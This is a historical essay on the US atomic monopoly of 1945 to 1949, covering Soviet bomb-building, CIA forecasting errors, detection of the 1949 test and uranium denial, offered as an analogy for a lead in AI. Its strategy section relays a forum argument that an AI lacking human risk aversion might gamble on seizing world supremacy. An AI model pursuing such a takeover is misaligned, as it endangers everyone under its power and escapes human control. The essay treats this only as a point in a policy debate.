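# The American atomic monopoly of 1945 to 1949 as a precedent for a short-lived lead in AI

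## The four years of the monopoly and the question they are used to answer

From 16 July 1945 to 29 August 1949 the United States was the only country that had exploded an atomic bomb. This atomic monopoly began with an American test in the New Mexico desert in the last weeks of the Second World War and ended with a Soviet test in Kazakhstan, years before most American officials expected it. During those four years the United States did not attack the Soviet Union, and it did not get an agreement that would have prevented other countries from acquiring the bomb. Britain first tested a bomb in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964.

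The episode now also interests people who think about artificial intelligence. Many of them expect one country or company to reach transformative AI, meaning AI able to change the economy and the balance of power on the scale of the industrial revolution, some time before its nearest rival does. The monopoly is a well-documented case of a government with a lead, meaning the time between one side reaching a capability and its nearest rival reaching it. The Americans' advantage in 1945 was mostly a set of factories that nobody else had.

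### What it takes to make an atomic bomb

An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission. When a neutron strikes the nucleus of certain heavy atoms, the nucleus splits, releasing energy and two or three more neutrons, which can split further nuclei. With enough fissile material (enriched uranium or plutonium) in one place, the reaction multiplies within about a millionth of a second and the material explodes.

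The work starts with uranium ore. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain the explosion. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238. The two are chemically almost identical and differ in weight by little more than 1%, so an enrichment plant has to sort them by weight, usually by repeating a slight separation many times. The alternative is a reactor, in which a controlled chain reaction turns some of the uranium-238 into plutonium. Workers then dissolve the intensely radioactive fuel and extract the plutonium chemically. The Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme, took both routes at once. At Oak Ridge, Tennessee, it pursued three enrichment methods in parallel, according to the National Park Service's *What is the Manhattan Project?*, and at Hanford, Washington, it built large reactors and separation plants for plutonium.

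Designers must then bring the material together before it blows itself apart. A gun that fires one piece of metal into another is enough for uranium. Plutonium needs implosion, in which a shell of ordinary explosives squeezes a ball of the metal from all sides. Finally, the bomb has to reach its target. In 1945 that took a specially modified B-29 bomber, because each weapon weighed between four and five tonnes.

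The historian Alex Wellerstein (2013), in *The price of the Manhattan Project*, shows how unevenly the money fell across these steps.

| Site or purpose | What it supplied | Cost to the end of 1945 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge | Enriched uranium | $1,188 million | 63% |
| Hanford | Plutonium | $390 million | 21% |
| Raw materials | Mostly uranium | $103 million | 5% |
| Los Alamos | The design of the bombs | $74 million | 4% |
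| Other research, overhead, heavy water | Support and back-up | $134 million | 7% |

One enrichment plant at Oak Ridge cost nearly seven times as much as Los Alamos, the laboratory where the famous physicists worked. Nearly three-quarters of all spending went on building plants rather than running them, so the United States came out of the war with a system for producing bombs as well as the few it had made. Wellerstein argues that physicists worldwide already knew much of the basic science, and that the hard parts were the chemistry, the metallurgy and the engineering of the plants. He likewise attributes the German failure to scientists never getting from laboratory understanding to industrial production.

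Spending is only a rough guide to how long the work took, but the Soviet timeline also suggests that fissile material was scarcer than ideas. Soviet scientists started a small research reactor in late 1946 and a production reactor in mid-1948. They had plutonium metal in 1949 and exploded a bomb within months. The Americans were also short of material more than ideas. Wellerstein relates that after the first test, J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, suggested reworking the uranium meant for a single gun-type bomb into several implosion bombs. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, refused because he wanted the weapon ready as soon as possible.

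### From Trinity to Truman's announcement

The United States exploded the first atomic device, which used plutonium, in the Trinity test on 16 July 1945. On 6 August an American aircraft dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima, and on 9 August another dropped a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki. Japan announced its surrender on 15 August.

Britain and Canada also contributed to the project behind these bombs. British scientists worked at Los Alamos, and Canada supplied uranium and housed one of the plants that made heavy water, a back-up in case graphite did not work in the Hanford reactors. Neither country had a bomb of its own before 1949. The word "monopoly" therefore refers to tested bombs, not to the knowledge of how to make them.

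*On the Organization of Work on Uranium* (1942), a Soviet State Defense Committee decree of 28 September, ordered the Academy of Sciences to resume research on fission and to report by April 1943 on whether a uranium bomb was possible. The all-out effort began only after Hiroshima. On 20 August 1945, two weeks after the bombing, Stalin signed an order of the Soviet State Defense Committee (1945) that set up a Special Committee under Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police. The Special Committee was responsible for surveying for uranium at home, mining it in countries such as Bulgaria and Czechoslovakia, creating an industry to process it, building atomic plants, and producing the bomb. Stalin also put Beria in charge of foreign intelligence on the subject and barred outside bodies from even requesting information about the work without permission. A history from the Wilson Center,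 a research institute in Washington, describes the Special Committee's authority as "practically unlimited".

The following June, the USSR Council of Ministers' *On Development of Soviet Atomic Weapons* (1946) assigned a new design bureau to build two bombs, a plutonium bomb like the device tested at Trinity and a uranium bomb like the one dropped on Hiroshima.

In 1946 the United States also proposed international control, under which a world body rather than states would own or run all dangerous atomic activity. Stalin rejected the plan. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* recounts that by the time a civilian Atomic Energy Commission took over from the army in January 1947, Groves had spent sixteen months struggling to keep the programme a priority in peacetime, and a contest with the Soviet Union had replaced the euphoria of victory. The sharpest crisis of the period began on 24 June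 1948, when Soviet forces closed the roads, railways and canals into the western sectors of Berlin. American and British aircraft supplied the city until Stalin lifted the blockade on 12 May 1949.

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, which it called RDS-1 and the Americans called Joe-1, on 29 August 1949. The bomb was about as powerful as the one dropped on Nagasaki. The Soviet government did not announce the test, but American aircraft collected radioactive debris over the northern Pacific. According to William Burr (2019), an analyst at the National Security Archive, President Harry Truman received the first report on 9 September, when the director of central intelligence told him of abnormal radioactivity and said the most likely cause was an atomic explosion in Asia. Truman made the news public on 23 September. London and Ottawa released it at the same time, according to a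 newspaper report from the next day (*Russians Have Bomb*, Papers Past).

In his statement, Truman spoke of "an atomic explosion" and avoided the word "bomb" (Truman Library, 1949). He said his government had always taken this development into account. He had some grounds for saying so, because in November 1945 he and the British and Canadian prime ministers had declared that no single nation could keep a monopoly of atomic weapons. They had not said when the monopoly would end, however, and American officials misjudged the date.

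### The prize that people expect from a lead in AI

The main term in this debate, "decisive strategic advantage", comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). A project has one when its technological and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Bostrom treats whether a project with that ability would go on to form a "singleton" as a separate question. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, which might be a democracy or a tyranny.

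Some people expect the first developer of transformative AI to gain an advantage of this size. One reason, set out in IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, is that AI able to do AI research could speed up its own improvement, so a small early lead would grow into a very large one. If so, being first is worth a great deal of money and risk. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, argued for speed in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his *Situational Awareness* (2024), writing that superintelligence, AI well beyond human ability, would give "a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". That same year, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a Manhattan Project-style programme to build artificial general intelligence first.

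Opponents of such a race also cite the atomic case. In a 2025 essay for the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz points out that the American bomb led the Soviet Union to build its own, and warns that an American bid for dominance through AI could draw a similar response from China. Mateusz also asks what the United States would do with a lead. In the 1950s it was well ahead of the Soviet Union, which was catching up, and it did not strike. Mateusz takes this as significant evidence that it would not strike China over AI either.

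That example is weaker because it comes from the 1950s, when the Soviet Union had atomic bombs, so American restraint may owe as much to fear of retaliation as to reluctance. The monopoly of 1945 to 1949 is a better test because the Soviet Union could not retaliate in kind, although its army could still have overrun much of western Europe.

Bostrom draws a less comforting lesson from the same restraint. He calls the case only "vaguely analogous", but he thinks it possible that the United States held a decisive military lead over everyone else in those years, or could have built one. It could have built up its arsenal and threatened to destroy the industry behind any rival's nuclear program, or traded its monopoly for a strong world government, a United Nations without vetoes that alone held nuclear weapons. An attempt at conquest would have done moral, human and economic harm that Bostrom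 thinks almost unimaginable. A state that could disarm all the others without killing anyone would do far less harm, so he concludes that a future power with superintelligence would be more likely to use its advantage. If the prospect of such harm was what held the Americans back, their restraint gives little reason to expect the same from a state that could avoid most of it.

### Duration, power and willingness

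Much of this disagreement comes from treating three questions as one: how long the lead lasted, what the United States could have achieved with it, and what the country was willing to do.

Bostrom puts the gap between the first American and the first Soviet fission bomb at very roughly 49 months. His gaps for other Cold War technologies range from one month, for putting a human into space, to 60 months, for missiles that carry several separately aimed warheads. Stalin began an all-out project 35 days after the Trinity test, so the Soviet Union spent almost all of the 49 months building its bomb. The gap was similar at an earlier stage of the work, since the first American reactor ran in December 1942 and the first Soviet one about four years later. But the United States stayed ahead in the number of usable bombs long after 1949. An estimate of how long a lead in AI would last therefore has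 to specify which capability the rival must match.

It is harder to judge what the lead could have achieved, because nobody tried. In the comments on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, JoshuaFox suggested that the United States could have dominated the world by attacking Soviet cities with its few bombs and quickly making more. Lumifer answered that the Soviet Union had lost a large part of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942 and had recovered, so losing a few cities would not have crippled it. Neither gave figures for bombs, aircraft or targets, on which the answer depends. Grace added that even if a country as large as the United States could have dominated the world this way, a small group inside it would have found that hard.

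A third participant, Larks, argued that a government would probably decline an even chance of world supremacy or destruction, while an AI without that aversion to risk might accept. This argument is about willingness to gamble, so it does not depend on the true odds in 1946.

Truman's decision not to attack the Soviet Union is weak evidence about a government's willingness to use a decisive strategic advantage if the bombs of 1946 could not have defeated the Soviets, because holding back would then have been ordinary prudence. It is much stronger evidence if they could have. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* argues that what counts as a decisive advantage depends partly on the holder's values. A government that will not kill millions of people except in self-defence has fewer real options than its number of bombers would suggest.

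Truman and his advisers also had to choose without knowing how long the lead would last. In the summer of 1947, an American planner who expected the first Soviet bomb in 1953 believed the lead would last about six more years, but it lasted little more than two.

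## Forecasting and detecting the first Soviet bomb

Almost every American forecast put the first Soviet bomb too late, and the CIA's most probable date, mid-1953, was nearly four years late. *How Long Until Armageddon?*, by the historian Michael Gordin, collects forecasts by officials, scientists and journalists. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, by Donald Steury (2005), who worked as a historian at the CIA, traces the agency's own forecasts. The table lists most of the forecasts from both, plus two for April 1947 from *Detecting the Soviet Bomb* (Friedman, Lockhart and Blifford, 1996). It counts the Central Intelligence Group, which became the CIA in 1947, as the CIA.

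| Date | Forecaster | Expected first Soviet bomb |
|---|---|---|
| September 1945 | General Groves, to the War Department | 1952 to 1955 at a peacetime pace |
| 9 October 1945 | Groves, to the House | 1950 to 1965 |
| 18 October 1945 | Leo Szilard, physicist | About 1951 |
| 29 November 1945 | Groves, to the Senate | 1960 to 1965 |
| 10 December 1945 | Arthur Vandenberg, senator | About 1947 |
| April 1946 | Vandenberg | By 1951 |
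| 1946 | Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | About 1951 |
| 31 October 1946 | CIA | 1950 to 1953 |
| April 1947 | Groves and Oppenheimer | About 1957 |
| April 1947 | Naval Intelligence | 1952 at the earliest |
| 1 June 1947 | CIA, "worst case" | January 1950 |
| 15 December 1947 | CIA | Probably not before 1953 |
| May 1948 | Arthur Compton, physicist | 1952 at the earliest, perhaps after 1970 |
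| 6 July 1948 | CIA | Mid-1953, or mid-1950 at the earliest |
| 23 July 1948 | British Joint Intelligence Committee | By January 1951 |
| November 1948 | William Laurence, journalist | About 1952 |

### What the engineers and the physicists expected

Between September and November 1945, Groves gave three estimates of how long another country would need to build an atomic bomb. In September he allowed the Soviets three years for the science and five for the industrial problems if they made a major effort, or seven to ten years at a normal peacetime pace. In October he said five to twenty years, depending on how hard a country tried and how far it neglected secrecy. In November he said a project run in complete secrecy would take fifteen to twenty years, and more likely twenty. The estimates do not strictly contradict one another, because each rested on a different condition, but a listener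 who remembered only the numbers would have thought the expected date had moved a decade later.

Groves had asked the companies that built his plants. Houghton (2014), in *(W)Archives*, describes a May 1945 call in which an official of DuPont, which built Hanford, told Groves that Soviet workers at an ammonia plant in Moscow had let the machinery "pound itself to death". On 1 June four industrialists gave their views to the Interim Committee, which advised on postwar atomic policy. DuPont's president thought the Soviets would need at least four or five years to build a plant like Hanford, even with the basic plans. The president of Westinghouse thought that with captured German scientists they might have an electromagnetic enrichment plant fully operating after three years. The vice-president of Union Carbide estimated that a gaseous diffusion plant, which enriches uranium by forcing it as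 a gas through millions of fine barriers, would take them at least ten years.

A country needs only one source of fissile material, so the forecast should have been based on the quickest of these routes. Groves instead reasoned from the whole American effort. In June 1948 he wrote in the *Saturday Evening Post* that the Soviets could not have built a bomb within a decade even if the United States had sent them every blueprint on the day Japan surrendered. He pointed out that the diffusion plant alone had taken 12,000 construction drawings. Houghton calls this mirror-imaging, the assumption that a rival will follow one's own methods. The Soviets made plutonium first, without waiting for a diffusion plant, and had a production reactor running less than three years after Hiroshima.

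Many physicists had met their Soviet colleagues between the wars and thought them as able as the scientists at Los Alamos. Bethe and Seitz assessed several countries, including the Soviet Union, Sweden and Argentina, on their incentives, scientific talent, technology, starting point and access to uranium, and concluded that five years would be enough to build a bomb. Other physicists were less impressed. Oppenheimer wrote in April 1948 that the Soviet Union would not have a bomb "for a long time to come", and in 1954 he admitted that this had been a bad guess. According to Houghton, Truman thought that the Soviets would never match the American achievement, although he later said that his government had always expected them to.

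### How the CIA arrived at 1953

The first official estimate, in October 1946, took up one paragraph in a survey of Soviet weapons. The analysts expected the Soviets to bring a bomb "to the stage of production" between 1950 and 1953 and to have a quantity of them by 1956. They warned that this was educated guesswork at best. They based it on the state of Soviet science and industry, the past record of Soviet scientists and of the Germans working for them, and the American experience. Steury argues that they used the American experience as their framework and stretched the other evidence to fit it.

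Most of these analysts were physicists and engineers from the Manhattan Project's own intelligence section. They had hoped to follow the Soviet project through published papers, but Soviet nuclear physicists had stopped discussing their work openly when the war began. Gordin writes that the United States also had no agents in the Soviet Union. In 1949 the CIA began parachuting in former Soviet citizens, but the Soviet authorities immediately arrested almost all of them and shot them.

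The analysts therefore turned to things they thought they could measure, above all uranium ore. The United States and Britain had bought up nearly all the known rich deposits outside the Soviet Union, and prewar geological surveys showed little good ore within it. The analysts also believed that export controls were starving the Soviet project of equipment. Steury thinks this belief in Soviet isolation probably explains why the expected date of the first Soviet bomb slipped towards 1953.

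On 6 July 1948, the CIA's director, Admiral Roscoe Hillenkoetter, sent Truman the *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*. He wrote that it was "remotely possible" that the Soviets would complete a bomb by mid-1950, but that mid-1953 was the most probable date. He also reported that Soviet uranium reserves were larger than analysts had supposed, so he raised the number of bombs that the Soviets might have in 1955 to at most 20 if they built the first in 1953, and at most 50 if they built it in 1950. He did not bring the date forward, although the supposed shortage of uranium was one of the main reasons for putting it so late. Some of his evidence did support a late date, because the agency had learned that the lack of progress seriously disturbed "the highest Soviet authority" in the summer of 1947.

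The CIA repeated the July 1948 dates on 24 August 1949, five days before the test.

### The calcium from Bitterfeld

The agency had evidence that its uranium figures were too low. Calcium can turn uranium fluoride into the metal that fuels a reactor, but it must be extremely pure, because traces of boron or similar elements absorb neutrons and stop the chain reaction. In December 1946 an engineer from a former I. G. Farben chemical works at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, told the Americans that the plant had begun making 500 kilograms of calcium a day.

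In *Chasing Bitterfeld Calcium*, Henry Lowenhaupt, an intelligence analyst who worked on the case, recounts that his section confirmed by mid-January 1947 that the Soviets wanted 30 tons of calcium a month, distilled for purity. American firms made three to five tons a year for all non-atomic uses. German industry had used about five tons a month of a less pure metal for radio tubes during the war. In July 1947 a source inside the Bitterfeld works supplied shipping papers for three railway wagons of calcium bound for Elektrostal, near Moscow, where a team of German specialists was making uranium metal. Later that year an American laboratory tested samples and found them pure enough for making reactor fuel.

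That much calcium could yield up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. In their report of 1 June 1947, the analysts inferred that the Soviets seemed to be building two plutonium reactors with a total power of 500 megawatts, about as much as two of the reactors then at Hanford. But by the analysts' own figures, the Soviets had only 514 tons of uranium oxide in hand and 2,200 tons of uranium in the ground. At 60 tons a month, that supply would have run out in less than four years.

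Either the ore figure was wrong or the Soviets were planning plants that they did not have enough ore to supply. The analysts kept the ore figure and concluded that the programme was going badly. The same conflict arose in mid-1949, when the Soviets had enough distilled calcium to make 1,500 tons of uranium metal but the ore estimate allowed for a probable 850 tons and a possible 1,320. The analysts again kept the ore estimate and concluded that the programme was small enough to fit it.

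The purity of the calcium was also a clue to the type of reactor. A plutonium reactor of this kind needs a material to slow its neutrons, usually graphite or heavy water. A graphite reactor needs purer fuel than a heavy-water one, and the Soviet specifications were strict enough for graphite. Lowenhaupt later found it odd that nobody had concluded that the first reactor would use graphite.

Better intelligence about Soviet heavy water made the American forecast worse. In a State Department note on the joint estimate of 1 July 1949, R. Gordon Arneson called it the first to rest on positive, reliable intelligence rather than educated guesses. There was proof of a large Soviet heavy-water programme, but not even a low-grade rumour of reactor graphite. If the Soviets relied on heavy water alone, Arneson wrote, they could not make enough plutonium for a bomb before mid-1951. The committee kept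 mid-1950 as the earliest date only because the Soviets appeared to have finished a plant for extracting plutonium. The first Soviet bomb did not depend on heavy water. According to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*, Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet project, had told Stalin in 1946 that he had chosen graphite because it was quicker.

Lowenhaupt blames hubris for the treatment of the calcium evidence. Steury suggests that analysts trained as scientists trusted geological data more than reports from secret sources. He also points to a lack of attention, since the CIA's estimates office wrote about 80 estimates between 1946 and 1949 and devoted none to the Soviet bomb. A month after the test, Willard Machle, the agency's head of scientific intelligence, complained of an "almost total failure" and blamed estimates of Soviet ore that relied entirely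 on prewar geology.

By Lowenhaupt's account, the analysts added each new calcium figure to the estimates of 1948 and 1949 as soon as they had it. But whenever the calcium evidence conflicted with the ore evidence, they trusted the ore evidence.

### The American timetable applied to the Soviet project

In the June 1947 report, the analysts also worked out a "worst case". They assumed that the Soviets had just started a very small pilot reactor, as the Americans had in December 1942, and would go on from there at the American pace. That gave January 1950 as the earliest possible date for a bomb. The method was good, because the Soviets did keep close to the American pace. They started their first reactor in December 1946, about six months earlier than the analysts had assumed, and tested a bomb in August 1949.

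| | First chain reaction | First test | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2 December 1942 | 16 July 1945 | About 31.5 months |
| Soviet Union | 25 December 1946 | 29 August 1949 | About 32 months |

The two intervals differ by only three weeks. Counting 31.5 months from 1 June 1947 gives mid-January 1950, the CIA's date. Counting from the day the Soviet reactor actually started gives 8 August 1949. The worst-case estimate was about four and a half months too late, entirely because the CIA did not know that the reactor had been running since Christmas 1946.

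The analysts also had a hint that the reactor was running. In November 1946 the Soviets had sent Bitterfeld purity requirements derived from theory, and in February 1947 they replaced these with more realistic ones. Lowenhaupt and his colleagues attributed the new requirements to a smaller experiment that could not sustain a chain reaction. He later realised that the change came from running the reactor.

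By 1948 and 1949 the analysts believed that the first Soviet reactor had started in the middle or towards the end of 1947. If the Soviets took as long as the Americans had to get from a first reactor to a bomb, a start in late 1947 would give them one by mid-1950, the CIA's earliest date. The most probable date, mid-1953, implied that they would take five and a half to six years, about twice as long as the Americans. Nobody had observed this slower pace. The analysts inferred it from the assumption that the Soviets lacked uranium and equipment, and it accounts for three of the nearly four years by which the most probable date was wrong.

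Steury blames the failure partly on analysts' use of the American project's pace to predict the Soviet one. He argues that this made no allowance for what the Soviets gained from published information, spies, German scientists and the certainty that a bomb could work. But from the first chain reaction onwards, the Soviets took almost exactly as long as the Americans had, perhaps because these advantages roughly cancelled out the poorer ore and the damage of the war. With only two countries to compare, the close match may also be luck. Still, the analysts' forecasts would have been far more accurate if they had kept to the American pace instead of adjusting it for Soviet backwardness.

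They also dated the start of the all-out effort too late. In the reconstruction that Lowenhaupt quotes, they wrote that the Soviets had no coordinated plan in August 1945, but Stalin set up Beria's Special Committee that month. Many Americans did not know that Soviet atomic research had resumed during the war. Time's *Russian Manhattan Project* reported that researchers at the RAND Corporation, which worked for the Air Force, later established that it had, mostly from Soviet scientific journals.

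### Why informed people gave longer estimates

Gordin notes that people with more access to secret information tended to expect a later bomb. Groves had the most access and gave the longest estimates. Unlike most commentators, he knew that the Americans and British controlled 97% of the world's known uranium. He also knew how hard the plants had been to build. Compton and Oppenheimer each knew part of this. Senator Vandenberg, an outsider, at first guessed two years.

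The pattern has exceptions. Szilard and Bethe had worked on the Manhattan Project and still predicted a Soviet bomb in five or six years, so a forecaster's profession may have mattered as much as access to the project. Groves, an engineer who had overseen the Pentagon's construction, gave most weight to the kind of work he knew to be difficult.

Gordin does not think the physicists understood the problem better than Groves did. The obstacles Groves named, such as the shortage of uranium and the ruined economy, were the ones that most delayed the Soviets. But Groves wrongly assumed that a poor country would not put a bomb ahead of everything else. Stalin could do so while his people went hungry, and he could also take industrial equipment from eastern Europe. State terror could speed up mining and construction but not physics, so the physicists, who had mostly counted the time needed for the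 physics, came closer to the real date.

He also argues that "five years" became a habit, and that people who said it in 1945 said it again in 1947 and 1949, each time counting from the present. The forecasts in the table only partly support this. The physicists of 1945 and 1946 pointed to 1951, and Compton and Laurence in 1948 pointed to 1952, a slip of one year in about two and a half. The CIA made a different mistake by keeping the same most probable date after July 1948, although its analysts learned a good deal over the following year.

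Gordin points out that most forecasters did not specify what they meant by the Soviet Union "having the bomb." It could mean knowing how to make one, running a reactor, producing fissile material, testing a bomb, holding a stockpile or being able to hit the United States. Several forecasters could therefore all predict five years while expecting different things.

The CIA's first estimate, in 1946, was that the Soviets would bring a bomb to the production stage between 1950 and 1953. This was too late for the first test but close for production. According to Burr (2009), the Soviets had only a handful of deliverable weapons at the end of 1951 and did not make them in quantity until 1953. By July 1948, however, the agency was giving the same years for the completion of a single bomb.

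These forecasters had a fairly easy task, as Gordin points out. They were watching one rival and one technology, which their own country had already built. People who forecast artificial general intelligence have many competitors to watch and do not agree on what would count as building it.

### Detecting the test

The United States nearly had no way to detect a Soviet test. In April 1947 Lewis Strauss, a banker who had just joined the Atomic Energy Commission, asked what the government was doing to watch for one and learned that it was doing nothing, according to Invention & Technology's *How To Detect An Atomic Bomb*. Intelligence officers considered listening for the explosion, measuring the shock in the ground, or collecting radioactive debris from the air. Hillenkoetter said a working system would take two years. That September General Dwight Eisenhower, the army's chief of staff, gave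 the job to the air force.

Oppenheimer expected debris collection to fail because he thought a bomb exploded high in the air would leave particles too few and too small for a filter to catch. In March 1948 Frederick Henriques, the chief scientist of Tracerlab, a small Boston instrument company, calculated that the vaporised metal would condense into larger grains. American bomb tests in the Pacific that spring proved him right. Aircraft thousands of miles away picked up debris that included tiny metal spheres. Detection by sound and ground shock gave disappointing results. Daily flights from Alaska began in April 1949, less than five months before the Soviet test. If the Soviets had tested a year earlier, the Americans might well have missed the test.

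On 3 September 1949, a weather aircraft flying from Japan to Alaska brought back a filter exposed at 18,000 feet. Northrup and Rock report that the filter gave 85 counts a minute, 35 above the alert level. Natural events had caused all 111 previous alerts. Six days later, in *Report of Surveillance*, Hillenkoetter (1949) gave Truman four possible causes: an atomic explosion in Asia, a volcano, gases from the American plant at Hanford, and waste or an accident at a Soviet plant. A volcano north of Japan had been active on 2 September.

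Tracerlab's chemists could tell these apart by dating the debris. They dissolved the filters and separated the fission products, each of which decays at its own fixed rate. Barium-140 loses half its atoms in about 13 days and zirconium-95 in about 64, so 13 days after an explosion, half the barium but 87% of the zirconium remains. Fission produces the two in known proportions, so the chemists could calculate a sample's age from the ratio that remained. An explosion creates all these isotopes at once, so every pair gives the same date, whereas a reactor creates them over weeks or months, so the dates from a leak or a plant accident would disagree.

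The dates agreed, and Tracerlab put the explosion at midnight Greenwich time on 29 August, within an hour of the true time. The debris contained plutonium and uranium-238, so the chemists deduced that it came from a plutonium bomb with a uranium shell, like the one dropped on Nagasaki.

Others checked the finding independently. According to Burr, the Los Alamos laboratory analysed a separate sample, the navy found fission products in rainwater from Alaska and Washington, and British aircraft, alerted by the Americans, sampled the same air north of Scotland. Meteorologists traced the air mass back to an explosion between 27 and 29 August. A panel that included Oppenheimer reviewed the evidence and endorsed it.

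On 20 September, after the panel had finished its work, the CIA's estimates office had still not heard the news and issued a paper giving mid-1953 as the most probable date of the first Soviet bomb. Burr attributes this to how little contact the office had with scientific intelligence.

### Why Truman announced it

The military wanted to publish the news at once, but Truman waited. His aide George Elsey recorded why in notes filed with the White House's *Statement by the President* (1949). Truman wanted to be certain, and he knew that Britain was about to devalue the pound, on 18 September, and thought two shocks together would be too much. On 19 September the State Department began drafting answers to likely questions. Two days later Truman was still not ready, and Savage noted in *Memorandum by the Executive Secretary of the Policy Planning Staff* (1949) that the American secretary of state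 and the British foreign secretary both advised against an announcement at that time. The president's press secretary agreed, fearing that a presidential statement would over-dramatise the event for a public that already faced possible strikes.

Truman announced the Soviet test on 23 September. Officials in three governments already knew about it, and Burr writes in *National Security Archive Publishes New Documents on the First Soviet Nuclear Test* that the White House wanted to forestall a triumphant announcement from Moscow. Truman also used the statement to renew the American call for international control.

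His fear of an early Soviet announcement was unfounded. Stalin wanted to keep the test secret so as not to spur the Americans into building more bombs, and he did not know that they could detect one. The Soviet government replied that it had known the secret of the bomb since 1947 and had the weapon. According to a newspaper report of the time, Papers Past's *Grave Doubts Held*, officials in Washington answered that the United States would almost certainly have known of any earlier test. This was an overstatement, because regular detection flights had begun only that spring.

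On 17 October Hillenkoetter told a congressional committee that the CIA had been wrong by only "a few months" and that he did not think the test had taken the agency by surprise. He was counting from mid-1950, the earliest date in the estimates, which was ten months after the test. The committee's chairman then read out the date the agency had called most probable.

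## Denying the Soviet Union uranium, and how its project got round the denial

The CIA expected a late Soviet bomb mainly because it believed the Soviets lacked uranium. They did lack it in 1945, and Groves was trying to stop them from getting it.

### The Combined Development Trust

Before the war, uranium was used for little besides yellow pigment, so nobody had looked hard for it. Groves ordered a secret worldwide survey. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Combined Development Trust* (2014), his staff read tens of thousands of documents, most of them in foreign languages, and gathered information on more than fifty countries. In 1944 the United States and Britain founded the Combined Development Trust to buy up the uranium the survey found. The Trust also bought thorium, which a reactor can turn into another fissile isotope of uranium. To hide the spending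 from Congress, the Manhattan Project paid tens of millions of dollars into Groves's personal bank account.

Groves chaired the Trust and reported to the Combined Policy Committee, which was made up of senior American and British officials and a Canadian representative. His most important deal gave the Trust exclusive rights to the output of Shinkolobwe, a very rich mine in the Belgian Congo. By the end of 1945 the Brazilian and Dutch governments had also agreed to keep their uranium and thorium from the Soviet Union. The State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* for December 1945 record that the Trust was trying to get complete control of Portugal's deposits, and that the British had secured control over exports of thorium-bearing sand from Travancore, in southern India. Groves told the Committee that he wanted exclusive control of all supplies worldwide.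 He wanted to mine the high-grade ore as early as possible and hoped to exhaust the Congo deposits within ten years. The Committee approved. Robert Patterson, the secretary of war, saw no alternative until other powers could give adequate assurances.

The purchases also supplied the American bomb programme. According to the State Department's *Memorandum on Allocation by the British Members of the Combined Policy Committee*, the Committee had decided in July 1945 that the United States would receive all the Trust's uranium while the war lasted, which left Britain with no reserve.

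### What the figure of 97% measured

Groves reported the results of the survey to Patterson on 3 December 1945, giving separate figures for three kinds of uranium supply (Groves, 1945, *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust to the Chairman of the Combined Policy Committee*).

| Kind of supply | Trust countries | Other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Output of the countries then producing | 97% | 3% |
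| Large lower-grade deposits that could soon be mined commercially | 60% (South Africa) | 40% (Sweden) |
| Large low-grade deposits usable in ten years or more, if cost did not matter | 35% (United States and India) | 65% (Soviet Union and Argentina) |

Gordin gives the 97% as a share of the world's known uranium, and the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History gives it as a share of all uranium ore. Groves's claim was narrower because it referred only to output, which depends on where companies have already opened mines. A government that badly wants uranium can open new ones, and the Trust's countries held only about a third of the low-grade ore that such a government might turn to.

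Groves knew this, and wrote that there was "no possibility" of controlling all the world's uranium and that the Soviets probably could not use their own ore "unless costs of production are completely disregarded". At the Committee's meeting that month he added that there was no evidence of high-grade deposits in the Soviet Union.

He also assumed that an atomic project needed a working stock of at least 100 tons of uranium and thorium. A rival therefore needed only a few hundred tons, a small share of the world's uranium, and might get them even if the Trust controlled nearly all current output.

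### Controls on equipment

The Americans also tried to withhold machinery. Lowenhaupt recounts that in April 1946 the United States put vacuum pumps under export control, which stopped an order from Amtorg, the Soviet trading organisation in New York. In 1947 his section learned that the calcium works at Bitterfeld was short of heat-resistant steel and was waiting for pumps from a firm in the American zone of Germany. The American command in Europe immediately stopped shipments of both to the Soviet zone.

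The controls became more systematic in 1948. In March, according to the State Department, the government set up an interdepartmental group, including the Atomic Energy Commission, to work on exports that would add to Soviet war potential. Arneson says the atomic controls rested on two lists, one mainly of items that the Commission formally regulated and the other of ordinary industrial goods that also had atomic uses.

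Soviet buyers still obtained many American goods despite the export controls. Lowenhaupt, in *On the Soviet Nuclear Scent*, traces about $3 million of goods, apparently for the atomic project, to a group at Amtorg whose head worked in New York from December 1946 to June 1948. The goods included the machinery for a complete plant to extract radium from uranium waste. He calls the effect of the controls on the Soviet timetable "problematical". He is more confident that they forced factories in the Soviet bloc to learn quickly how to make a wider range of equipment.

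### Seven tons of oxide

Kurchatov chose a graphite reactor, which made the uranium shortage worse. A graphite reactor needs tens of tons of natural uranium to run, because in a small pile too many neutrons escape and the chain reaction dies out. A heavy-water reactor needs less uranium, but the Soviets had too little heavy water. The New York Review of Books points out that they did not have the materials for either type until the summer of 1945.

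Kurchatov had run Laboratory No. 2 in Moscow, the centre of the research, since 1943. Oleynikov (2000), in *German Scientists in the Soviet Atomic Project*, reports that the laboratory had fewer than 100 staff and seven tons of uranium oxide in May 1945. Soviet industry had made its first kilogram of uranium metal only the previous autumn.

The Soviet Union had uranium in the ground but had hardly prospected for it. Mellor (2021), in *Soviet uranium boosters*, traces this to the 1917 revolution. The Bolsheviks suppressed private prospecting, and the scientists who took over the search struggled to get money for a mineral with no important practical use. Nearly all the deposits they knew of were in Central Asia, where the ore was mostly poor and scattered, and producing uranium from it cost ten times as much as producing any other metal. During the war the government reopened the Taboshar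 mine, in what is now Tajikistan, and searched widely in 1943 and 1944 but found no new deposits.

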